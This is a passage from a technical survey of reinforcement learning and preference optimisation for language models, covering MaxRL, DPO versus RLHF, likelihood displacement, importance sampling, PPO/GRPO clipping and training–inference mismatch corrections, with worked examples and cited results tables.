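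### Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a training method, MaxRL, and worked out what it optimises with a limited number of samples. They begin with the series

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k independent attempts all fail, which is 1 − pass@k. Taking gradients gives

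∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The later terms matter most on hard prompts, where a second or tenth attempt still adds a lot to the chance of success. At p = 0.5 the first term is half of the full gradient, but at p = 0.01 it is only 1%.

REINFORCE and MaxRL both estimate their gradients from N sampled responses, K of which are correct. REINFORCE sums ∇log π(y) over the correct responses and divides by N. MaxRL divides the same sum by K, and makes no update if K = 0. Because K varies from prompt to prompt, this changes the objective and not just the step size.

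The proof is short. When at least one response is correct, the average over the correct ones has expectation ∇log p. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so the expected update is

[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] ∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + … + (1/N) ∇pass@N

More samples only reduce the noise in REINFORCE's gradient estimate, but in MaxRL they also add terms to the objective and bring it closer to log p. With N samples, MaxRL weights ∇p by [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]/p. For 16 samples, this weight is 2.0 at a pass rate of 0.5 but only 14.9 at 0.01, where log p would give 100. It is lower because all 16 attempts fail 85% of the time at that pass rate, and the prompt then contributes nothing.

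The practical version also subtracts the average of ∇log π(y) over all N responses to reduce noise. In code, it subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by that mean, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Because the practical version skips groups with no correct response, the subtraction removes the last term of the series, so 16 samples give 15 terms.

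### Does the logarithm help in practice?

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on ImageNet classification, where cross-entropy can be computed exactly and compared with the sampled version. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely followed cross-entropy training, while REINFORCE hardly improved from its low initial pass rate.

They then trained a language model with 360 million parameters for up to 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives pass@k, the percentage of problems solved within k attempts. RLOO is a version of REINFORCE that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and PKPO trains directly on pass@k, here with k = 16.

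| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@128 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRL | 33.2 | 60.3 | 75.0 | 83.4 |
| PKPO | 30.7 | 53.6 | 67.2 | 75.9 |
| GRPO | 29.3 | 40.1 | 45.8 | 48.8 |
| RLOO | 27.5 | 38.8 | 44.6 | 48.5 |

MaxRL even beat PKPO at pass@16, which PKPO was trained to maximise. But RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-attempt scores after about ten passes, and MaxRL overtook them only after about thirty.

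The largest experiment used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and about 50,000 mathematics prompts. Training ran for 1,000 steps, each using 256 prompts with 16 responses per prompt. It was on-policy, with one update per batch of new responses and no KL penalty or entropy bonus. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks, and at high k it beat both the base model and GRPO in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark.

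The headline gain of up to 20 times is in the number of attempts needed when sampling after training. To reach the same pass@k, the model trained with GRPO needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many attempts on the main benchmarks, and up to 20.5 times as many on four others. These figures hold if a perfect verifier picks out a correct answer whenever there is one. Such a verifier is realistic for formal proofs and programs with good tests, but not for most questions.

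Without a verifier, one can choose the most common answer among thousands of samples. With answers chosen this way, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with MaxRL still beat the one trained with GRPO, but by a smaller margin. It scored 74.0% against 72.4% on MATH-500, 14.0% against 7.0% on BeyondAIME, and 26.7% against 23.3% on the 2025 AIME, where the difference was one problem out of thirty.

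Pass@k can rise without the solutions to each problem becoming more varied. On GSM8K, GRPO and RLOO drove the pass rates of individual training prompts towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL left many in between. Much of MaxRL's advantage may therefore come from not letting pass rates on hard prompts fall to 0. The logarithm does not preserve the proportions of different correct answers to the same prompt, since log p, like p, depends only on their total probability.

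Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer the logarithm of the pass rate, log p, over p itself. If a model is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly, all increasing functions of p have the same optimum, so the choice only affects the route training takes to reach it. They liken this to choosing between two standard classification losses, neither of which is always better. They also doubt that log p is a proper likelihood when a prompt has several correct answers, because no single answer has been observed. Tajwar and colleagues partly avoid this objection by defining the likelihood over the final answer and adding up the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that lead to it. That suits a mathematics problem with one answer better than their own maze task, where several paths could be correct. Their experiments show that the route training takes can matter a great deal, which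 Davis and Recht had left open.

### Between and beyond the two objectives

Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, covers both objectives by weighting ∇p by p^−γ. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning and γ = 1 gives maximum likelihood, but γ can also be between 0 and 1 or above 1. At a pass rate of 0.01, the weight is 10 for γ = 0.5, 100 for γ = 1 and 10,000 for γ = 2. As with MaxRL, a finite number of samples defines a truncated objective, and Zheng derives an unbiased estimator of that objective's gradient.

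The estimator multiplies the average of ∇log π(y) over the correct responses by a factor that depends on K. When all 16 responses in a group are correct, this factor is 1 for every γ. When only one is correct, it is 0.06 for γ = 0, 0.28 for γ = 0.5, 1 for γ = 1 and 8.5 for γ = 2. Values of γ above 1 therefore produce the largest updates when only one response is correct, which is also when the update's direction is noisiest.

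Zheng argues that being close to maximum likelihood is not enough reason to choose γ = 1, because the best value depends on the metric, how easily each prompt's pass rate can change and the noise in the gradient. Someone who cares only about pass@1 may gain more from prompts that the model nearly solves than from those it almost never solves. The argument is mathematical. Zheng gives a procedure for choosing γ but no training results to test it.

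Tajwar and colleagues provide some evidence by comparing MaxRL to an alternative with a weight of 1/(2√p), which corresponds to γ = 0.5, using the same hyperparameters for both. MaxRL did better at every k on the mazes and on GSM8K, and matched or beat the alternative when training the 4-billion-parameter model. Zheng warns that such comparisons can confuse the effect of the objective with the effect of update size, because changing the weights changes both.

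MaxRL needs answers that are simply right or wrong. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to rewards anywhere between 0 and 1 by treating every threshold τ as a separate test that a response can pass or fail. Their objective, TailRL, is the average log-probability of passing:

J = ∫₀¹ log P(r(y) > τ) dτ

With the rewards of A, B and C scaled to 0, 0.5 and 1, the reference model passes thresholds below 0.5 half the time and higher ones a fifth of the time. The weights on these probabilities are therefore 2 and 5, while maximising the expected reward would weight both by 1. The gradient has the same form as before, with best-of-k in place of pass@k:

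∇J = ∇best-of-1 + ½ ∇best-of-2 + ⅓ ∇best-of-3 + …

where best-of-k stands for the expected reward of the best of k samples. Training on this objective thus prepares a policy for best-of-n sampling without fixing n in advance. In a test on making programs run faster, policies trained with GRPO and RLOO collapsed into copying the original program, while the best of 1,024 samples from TailRL ran 7.7 times as fast.

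## Preference data: reward models and DPO as maximum likelihood

The previous sections took the reward as given. In RLHF, developers usually estimate it from comparisons, in which a rater chooses the better of two responses to the same prompt. They fit a reward model to these choices by maximum likelihood and then train the policy against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead fits the policy directly using the same likelihood, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the two methods have the same optimum under certain assumptions. Much of the later research concerns what happens when those assumptions fail.

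### From comparisons to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, converts a difference in reward into a probability:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

Here y₁ ≻ y₂ means that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂. If responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, raters prefer C to A 88.1% of the time. They prefer B to A 73.1% of the time, and C to B equally often. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time.

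Let y_w be the winner of a comparison and y_l the loser. The negative log-likelihood of m comparisons is

L(r) = −(1/m) Σ log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

This is the pretraining loss with two possible outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary. Suppose a fraction p̂ of raters prefer C to A, and the reward model predicts a fraction q. The average loss on this pair is

−p̂ log q − (1 − p̂) log(1 − q) = H(p̂) + KL(p̂ || q)

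so training a reward model minimises a forward KL from the raters' choices to its predictions. If p̂ is 0.881, a model that gives C and A equal rewards has a loss of 0.693 nats. The best possible loss is 0.365, and the difference of 0.328 is the KL divergence.

The best-fitting reward gap is log [p̂/(1 − p̂)]. If 88 of 100 raters choose C, p̂ is 0.88 and the gap is 1.99, close to the true value of 2. If all 100 choose C, no finite gap fits best, because the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows. Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the rewards, but this doesn't matter because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the tilted distribution.

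### Deriving DPO

Solving the formula for the tilted distribution for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

This looks useless at first, because nobody can compute Z. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β log [π*(y₁) / π_ref(y₁)] − β log [π*(y₂) / π_ref(y₂)]

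For the three answers with β = 1, log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] is −1.027 for A, −0.027 for B and 0.973 for C. Each value is the answer's reward minus log Z, where log Z is 1.027, so the values for C and A differ by exactly their reward gap of 2.

Rafailov and colleagues substituted this difference into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and replaced the unknown π* with the policy being trained:

L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(β log [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)])]

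The expectation is over the recorded comparisons, so training requires no new samples. Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The policy's implicit reward is r̂(y) = β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]. The loss has no separate KL penalty, because the formula for the tilted distribution already includes its effect.

The gradient is

∇L_DPO = −β E[σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) (∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l))]

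Gradient descent therefore raises the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's. The weight on each pair's gradient is the probability that the implicit rewards give to the opposite choice, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get larger weights. When training starts, every implicit reward is zero and every weight is 0.5. If C beats A, the first step with a learning rate of 1 raises C's score by 0.5, lowers A's by 0.5 and leaves B's unchanged.

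At the tilted distribution, the weight is 0.119 when C wins and 0.881 when A wins. Since C wins 88.1% of the time, the two kinds of update cancel on average. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out the weight could cause the model to degenerate. They also found that DPO, which includes the weight, matched or beat RLHF with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at summarisation and single-turn dialogue on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

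### What the equivalence assumes

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of C over A must equal those of C over B plus those of B over A. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, note that this assumption is unreasonable when the data combine many raters' preferences. Suppose half the raters assign rewards of 0, 4 and 8 to A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent. B then beats A 74% of the time, and C beats B equally often, so the model predicts that C beats A 89% of the time, when the true figure is 75%. This error affects both reward models and DPO.

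The comparisons must also cover the responses the policy could give. Suppose the dataset compares A with B but never includes C. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's, and is lowest when that ratio is 1.63. The policies (0.380, 0.620, 0) and (0.0038, 0.0062, 0.99) both have this ratio and therefore minimize the loss, even though the second nearly always gives an answer that no rater has judged. In RLHF, the reward model would assign C a reward without any data on it, but the KL penalty would still apply. If that reward were 0, the optimal policy would give C a probability of 0.132. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, conclude that DPO would need data covering every prompt and response to guarantee reaching the RLHF optimum.

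DPO also assumes that the policy can represent the tilted distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the policy cannot, DPO finds the closest reward function that the policy can express. Closeness here is a forward KL between preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the dataset. The result can therefore depend on which pairs the developers collected.

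Their example has three responses with the same reward gaps as A, B and C, but a uniform reference model. The policy has a single parameter, which raises B's score and lowers C's by the same amount. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, DPO raises B's score to match them, which lowers C's. With β = 1, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, and the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.845. RLHF with the true rewards would move the parameter the other way, giving C a probability of 0.66 and an expected reward of 1.42. More data of the same kind would not help DPO, because the example already assumes unlimited, correctly generated preferences.

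Many datasets contain only one judgement per pair, which makes every preference look certain. A flexible policy can then keep lowering the DPO loss by increasing the winner's odds, whatever β is. The RLHF optimum may not favour the winner. With the true rewards and β = 10, it gives A a probability of 0.465 and C only 0.227. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) therefore limits the equivalence to cases where the RLHF-optimal policy agrees with the preferences in the dataset.

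### When both probabilities fall

Rafailov and colleagues recommend drawing both responses from the reference model, but developers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models. If the policy would rarely write either response, learning which one is better may have little effect on what it writes. When the model that produced the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, which brings it closer to that model.

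The DPO loss can also fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency for both probabilities to go to zero. If each response had its own separate score, an update on one pair would raise the preferred response's score, lower the rejected one's and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred response would become more likely. Real networks share parameters across responses, so an update can lower both probabilities.

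Suppose a network scores short answers partly by how negative they are, with −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it favour less negative answers, which helps "Yes" most. If the three start with probabilities of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, subtracting each answer's score from its logit changes them to 0.47, 0.51 and 0.02. The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 8 to 22, so the loss falls, but the probability of "No" also falls by more than a third.

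Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) observed this in real models and called it likelihood displacement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while tokens including "Yes" became more likely. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely.

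The harmful kind also occurred in safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the problem to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations. Removing those pairs prevented the drop and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses. Their analysis also covers pairs sampled from the policy itself, so on-policy sampling is not a complete remedy.

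*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that an isolated update raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the other. The update also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one, and the paper suggests that such spillovers may cause displacement in larger datasets. The single-prompt results show that displacement can occur without a large dataset.

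### Drawing pairs from the target

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* that DPO's pairs should come from the optimal policy π*, because that is the policy DPO estimates. The Bradley–Terry likelihood is valid for a given pair however it was chosen, so their claim that DPO on other pairs is not strictly maximum likelihood is overstated. But the choice of pairs determines where a finite dataset makes the fit accurate. In the example, 12% of pairs drawn from the reference model compare B with C, the two answers that π* gives most often, compared with 31% of pairs drawn from π*.

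RSO first trains a reward model on the human comparisons. It then draws 64 responses per prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model and uses rejection sampling to select eight that approximate samples from π*. The reward model labels pairs of these, and the policy trains on them with the DPO loss. The table compares three sources of pairs for a 770-million-parameter policy. The judge columns give the percentage of responses that a language model preferred to a reference text, and the rater columns show how often people chose each method's response as the best of three.

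| Source of pairs | Summaries, judge | Summaries, raters | Dialogue, judge | Dialogue, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference dataset (DPO) | 67.7 | 21 | 24.0 | 15 |
| Fine-tuned model | 69.0 | 10 | 39.6 | 22 |
| RSO | 71.9 | 48 | 41.0 | 31 |

According to the judge, most of the gain in dialogue came from using the model's own responses with new labels, and rejection sampling added only 1.4 points. Human raters saw a larger benefit from rejection sampling, especially for summaries. The reward model had 11 billion parameters, so the small policy was also learning from a much larger model's labels. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, RSO still led DPO by a wide margin in dialogue (70.3 against 52.8), but by only one point in summarisation.

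Rejection sampling accepts few responses when β is small, so eight responses chosen from 64 candidates may approximate π* poorly. Xiong and colleagues propose lowering β in stages, using each stage's samples as the starting point for the next. If the best response's reward is 1 higher than a typical one's and β = 0.1, using eleven stages instead of one raises the acceptance rate from below one in 10,000 to more than 36% per stage.

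They also study an iterative form of DPO that collects new human comparisons in every round. One response comes from the current best policy and the other from a second policy, which can explore where the reward is uncertain. The KL penalty is always measured against the original model, which avoids the compounding that occurs in repeated rejection sampling.

### RLHF as two fits in sequence

Swamy and colleagues describe RLHF as two KL minimisations. The first fits a reward model to the preferences with forward KL, and the second fits the policy to that reward's tilted distribution with reverse KL. If the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, and the policy can represent the optimum, these two steps produce the same policy as fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood, as DPO does.

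This makes it hard to explain why RLHF often works better. The reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues studied the difference by training Pythia models to summarise, using DPO as the optimiser both offline and online. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. The online version drew 25 responses per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and trained on the best and worst as a preference pair. Online training performed better with the same starting model and number of gradient steps. It also improved a policy that offline DPO had already trained.

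They tested several explanations. Both versions used the same form of regularisation, so a difference in the penalty could not account for the whole gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rules. Offline DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly.

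Two findings support this. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of n summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy. Ordinary reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did. The evidence comes from one task and one family of models, and Swamy and colleagues say only that they found the least evidence against this explanation.

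### Online and offline training compared

Online training can also add new information if raters or an automatic checker label the new responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case. Let C_cov measure how poorly the initial policy covers the target. It is at most the largest ratio of their probabilities for any response, which is 2.65 in the example. In the worst case, the number of comparisons offline training needs to reach an error of ε in the policy's parameters grows as C_cov/ε². With on-policy DPO, C_cov multiplies only a logarithm of 1/ε, and the 1/ε² term does not contain it. Each round moves the policy closer to the target, so the next round's pairs are more informative. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, exact labels and a simple class of policies that includes the target.

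In their chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three rounds of on-policy DPO reached 45.4% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%. They also tested REBEL, which uses the previous round's policy as its reference. Its score peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while a version that corrected for the accumulated reward rose to 44.1%. The decline is small, but it is what we would expect from compounding.

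In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found larger differences with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They varied how often the model generating the responses received the latest weights. An automatic checker labelled the mathematics answers and a reward model labelled the chat responses. The table gives accuracy on Math500 and the win rate on AlpacaEval, in per cent.

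| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, new weights every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO, new weights every step | 58.1 | 75.2 |

A second judge gave lower win rates on AlpacaEval, but online DPO's was still far higher than offline DPO's, at 60.1% compared with 38.3%. In mathematics, updating the generator once every 100 steps gave 58.9%, as good as updating it every step.

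The advantage of online DPO may depend on the number of labels. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO on a protein structure prediction model, using a single protein and scoring predictions by their similarity to its known structure. With 100 labels, there was almost no difference. With 1,000, online DPO reached a mean score of 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 regardless of the number of labels.

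*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that off-policy pairs can work better than on-policy pairs at some stages of alignment. One possible reason is that a policy's own samples contain few good responses early on. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that online preference training is limited by what the policy produces. If the policy almost never gives answer C, its own pairs will rarely include C as the preferred answer, and a dataset from another model may be the only practical source of that comparison.

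## Importance sampling: learning from samples of the wrong distribution

Rejection sampling discards responses until the rest follow the target distribution. Importance sampling keeps every response and gives it a weight instead. Let μ be the distribution that produced the samples and p the distribution we want. For any quantity f(y), such as a reward or a gradient,

E_{y∼p}[f(y)] = Σ p(y) f(y) = Σ μ(y) [p(y)/μ(y)] f(y) = E_{y∼μ}[w(y) f(y)]

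where w(y) = p(y)/μ(y) is the importance ratio. If μ produces a response half as often as p would, each copy counts twice. In the example with three answers, the samples come from the reference model and the target is the tilted distribution:

| Answer | π_ref | π* | Importance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.179 | 0.358 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.292 | 0.973 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.529 | 2.645 |

The weighted average reward is 0.3 × 0.973 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.645 × 2 = 1.350, which is the expected reward under π*.

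The identity holds only if μ can produce everything that p can. Suppose we want an average under the reference model, but our samples come from the truncated model, which never produces C. A and B both have a ratio of 0.8, so the weights average 0.8 instead of 1, and no reweighting can recover C's contribution to the average.

For a real model, Z is unknown, so the weights are known only up to a constant. The usual remedy is to divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. If ten draws contain five A's, three B's and two C's, the weight exp(r) is 1 for each A, 2.718 for each B and 7.389 for each C, and the ten weights add up to 27.9. The three answers then have shares of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, which match the target distribution.

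### How many samples the weights are worth

Uneven weights make an average noisier, because a few samples dominate it. The effective sample size is the number of direct draws from p that would give about the same precision as N weighted draws:

N_eff = N / E_μ[w²]

In the example, the average squared ratio is 0.5 × 0.358² + 0.3 × 0.973² + 0.2 × 2.645² = 1.748, so N_eff is 57% of N. A hundred weighted draws are equivalent to about 57 draws from π*, whereas rejection sampling would keep 38 of them on average. The average of w² under μ equals the average of w under p, so it can't exceed the largest ratio. Rejection sampling keeps N divided by the largest ratio on average, so the effective sample size is never below that number.

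Even with this advantage, importance sampling takes at least exp(KL(p || μ)) draws per effective sample, the same minimum as rejection sampling.

The formula is also an approximation. Its derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) treats the weights as unrelated to the quantity being averaged. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) traces the formula to a 1992 manuscript by Kong, whose derivation stopped before reaching the version people now compute from a sample. In the example, the formula gives 57 effective draws out of 100, while the same kind of calculation done specifically for the average reward gives 79.

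A more dangerous error occurs when large weights are rare. Suppose a response has probability 0.001 under μ and 0.5 under p, and all other responses have equal weights. A batch of 100 draws misses that response 90% of the time. The weights in such a batch are all equal, although the true effective sample size is 0.4. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) therefore warns that the estimate is unreliable when the weights have a heavy tail.

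### Weighted maximum likelihood

Weights can go straight into the supervised fine-tuning loss:

L(π) = −(1/N) Σ_i w(y_i) log π(y_i)

If the samples y_i come from the reference model and the weights are w = π*/π_ref, the expected loss is the cross-entropy H(π*, π). Training on the weighted samples is therefore maximum likelihood with π* as the data source. It minimises the forward KL from π*, as does training on the responses kept by rejection sampling.

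This idea is older than language models. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) traces it to Dayan and Hinton in 1997 and Peters and Schaal in 2007. Reward-weighted regression uses the reward itself as the weight, so rewards must not be negative. Brun and Sun studied this update.

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) instead uses exp(A/β), where the advantage A is a response's reward minus the average reward for its prompt. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) proves that, for each prompt, the resulting fit is the forward-KL projection of the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. Subtracting the average doesn't change the relative weights of responses to the same prompt, but it does change the relative weights of different prompts when developers leave out Z. If every response to an easy prompt had a reward of 10 and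 β were 1, each response would have a weight of about 22,000 without the subtraction and 1 with it.

Exponential weights are always positive, so the loss never directly pushes down the probability of a response. It only pushes up the probability of bad responses less than that of good ones. Policy-gradient methods can use negative weights, which push the probability down directly.

### The policy gradient and stale batches

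The gradient of the expected reward is

∇E_{y∼π}[r(y)] = E_{y∼π}[A(y) ∇log π(y)], with A(y) = r(y) − b

The baseline b can be any number that does not depend on the response, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero over samples from π. With the reference model's average reward as the baseline, answers A, B and C have advantages of −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. The gradient with respect to each answer's score is its probability times its advantage, which is −0.35 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.26 for C.

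This formula needs samples from the current policy, so a batch is out of date after one update. Suppose an old policy gave A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The average reward was 0.55, so the gradients for the three scores were −0.275, 0.203 and 0.073. If we keep reusing this batch without a correction, the gradients stay the same however far the policy moves. B's score always rises fastest, and the policy eventually always answers B, although C has twice the reward. Multiplying each term by π(y)/μ(y) restores the true policy gradient. With exact averages, B's advantage then shrinks as B becomes more common, and C eventually takes over.

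Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that repeated steps on the same data often cause destructively large changes to the policy. But generating text takes a lot of computation, and large batches use the hardware better, so developers split a large batch into parts and update the policy after each one. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, made four updates per batch. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation*, made 16, so their last update used responses from a policy 15 updates old.

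Asynchronous systems add further delay. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) lists this among the common causes of off-policy data. Some machines generate text while others train the policy, so the policy may have changed several times before a long response is finished.

### Ratios and clipping in PPO and GRPO

PPO computes a ratio for each token. Let π_old be the policy that generated the batch:

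w_t = π(y_t | y_<t) / π_old(y_t | y_<t)

The objective for one token is

min( w_t A_t, clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit, and ε is often 0.2. Because of the minimum, a token stops contributing once its probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours:

| Advantage | Ratio below 1 − ε | Ratio within the limits | Ratio above 1 + ε |
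|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Gradient kept | Gradient kept | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Gradient kept | Gradient kept |

If the three answers are single tokens and training starts from the reference model, the gradients for B and C, which have positive advantages, become zero when their probabilities reach 0.36 and 0.24. The gradient for A becomes zero at 0.40. These probabilities add up to 1, so training on this batch can stop at (0.40, 0.36, 0.24). The expected reward has then risen from 0.70 to 0.84, and further progress requires new samples.

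GRPO uses the same ratio and clipping as PPO but calculates the advantage differently. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), instead compares each reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, and gives every token in a response the same advantage. GRPO allows several updates per batch, but the main DeepSeekMath run made only one. The policy had not changed since generating the batch, so every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect.

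Clipping biases the policy gradient estimate, because tokens outside the limits drop out of the average and which ones drop out depends on their advantages. Clipping also doesn't guarantee that the ratio stays within the limits. If a large step takes C from 0.20 to 0.30, its gradient is zero, so clipping doesn't move it back. When the advantage is negative, clipping sets no upper limit on the ratio, so a single token can still produce a very large update.

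The limits are proportional, so they restrict rare tokens most in absolute terms. A token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 on one batch, but a token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. Many developers therefore raise the upper limit. Zheng and colleagues used 1.27 for their GRPO baseline.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result as 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, while the same objective without clipping or a penalty scored −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. They also tried a penalty on KL(π_old || π), which scored 0.74 at best. This penalty limits how far each update moves from the policy that generated the last batch, unlike the RLHF penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference model.

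### Two engines, two probabilities

Even a fresh batch is slightly off-policy. Most systems generate text with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the training engine. Both use the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders and round differently, so they give the same token different probabilities. Let q be the token's probability in the inference engine and p its probability in the training engine, both before any update. The full ratio for a token splits into two factors:

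π/q = (π/p) × (p/q)

PPO and GRPO normally correct only for π/p, the change due to updates. The other factor, k = p/q, is the mismatch ratio.

The mismatch is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few selected parts of the network. A tiny rounding difference can change which parts the model selects, and the two engines then compute quite different results.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show how the ratio depends on the model's confidence. Let d be the difference between the token's log-odds in the two engines, log [p/(1 − p)] − log [q/(1 − q)]. Then

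k = p + (1 − p) exp(d)

If exp(d) = 4, the mismatch ratio k is 2.5 for a token with p = 0.5 but only 1.03 for one with p = 0.99. In the paper's measurements, the spread of d hardly depended on the model's confidence, so a fixed limit on k mostly affects tokens the model was unsure about.

Multiplying each token's gradient by k corrects its next-token distribution exactly, but the rare large ratios make the result noisy. Yu and colleagues found that tokens with k above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in a trained model. Several methods accept some bias to reduce it:

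- Truncation replaces k with min(k, C), for example with C = 2, so a token with a large ratio still counts, but less.
- Masking drops the token entirely. IcePop does this when k is outside a fixed interval, and KPop when the KL divergence between the engines' probabilities for that token is too large.
- Calibrated importance sampling, the method of Yu and colleagues, limits exp(d) instead of k. The weight becomes min(k, 1 + λ(1 − p)), with λ = 2.3 by default.

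For the two tokens above, truncation at 2 would reduce the weight of 2.5 to 2 and leave the weight of 1.03 unchanged. The calibrated limits are 2.15 and 1.023, so they reduce both weights. When p is very close to 1, the limit would be tight enough to clip differences caused by ordinary rounding error, so the method uses a minimum of 0.005 for the factor 1 − p.

Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent over three training runs:

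| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
| No correction | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact ratio | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Truncation | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| Masking (IcePop) | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| Higher precision (FP16) | 31.02 | 36.07 | 68.53 |
| Calibrated | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

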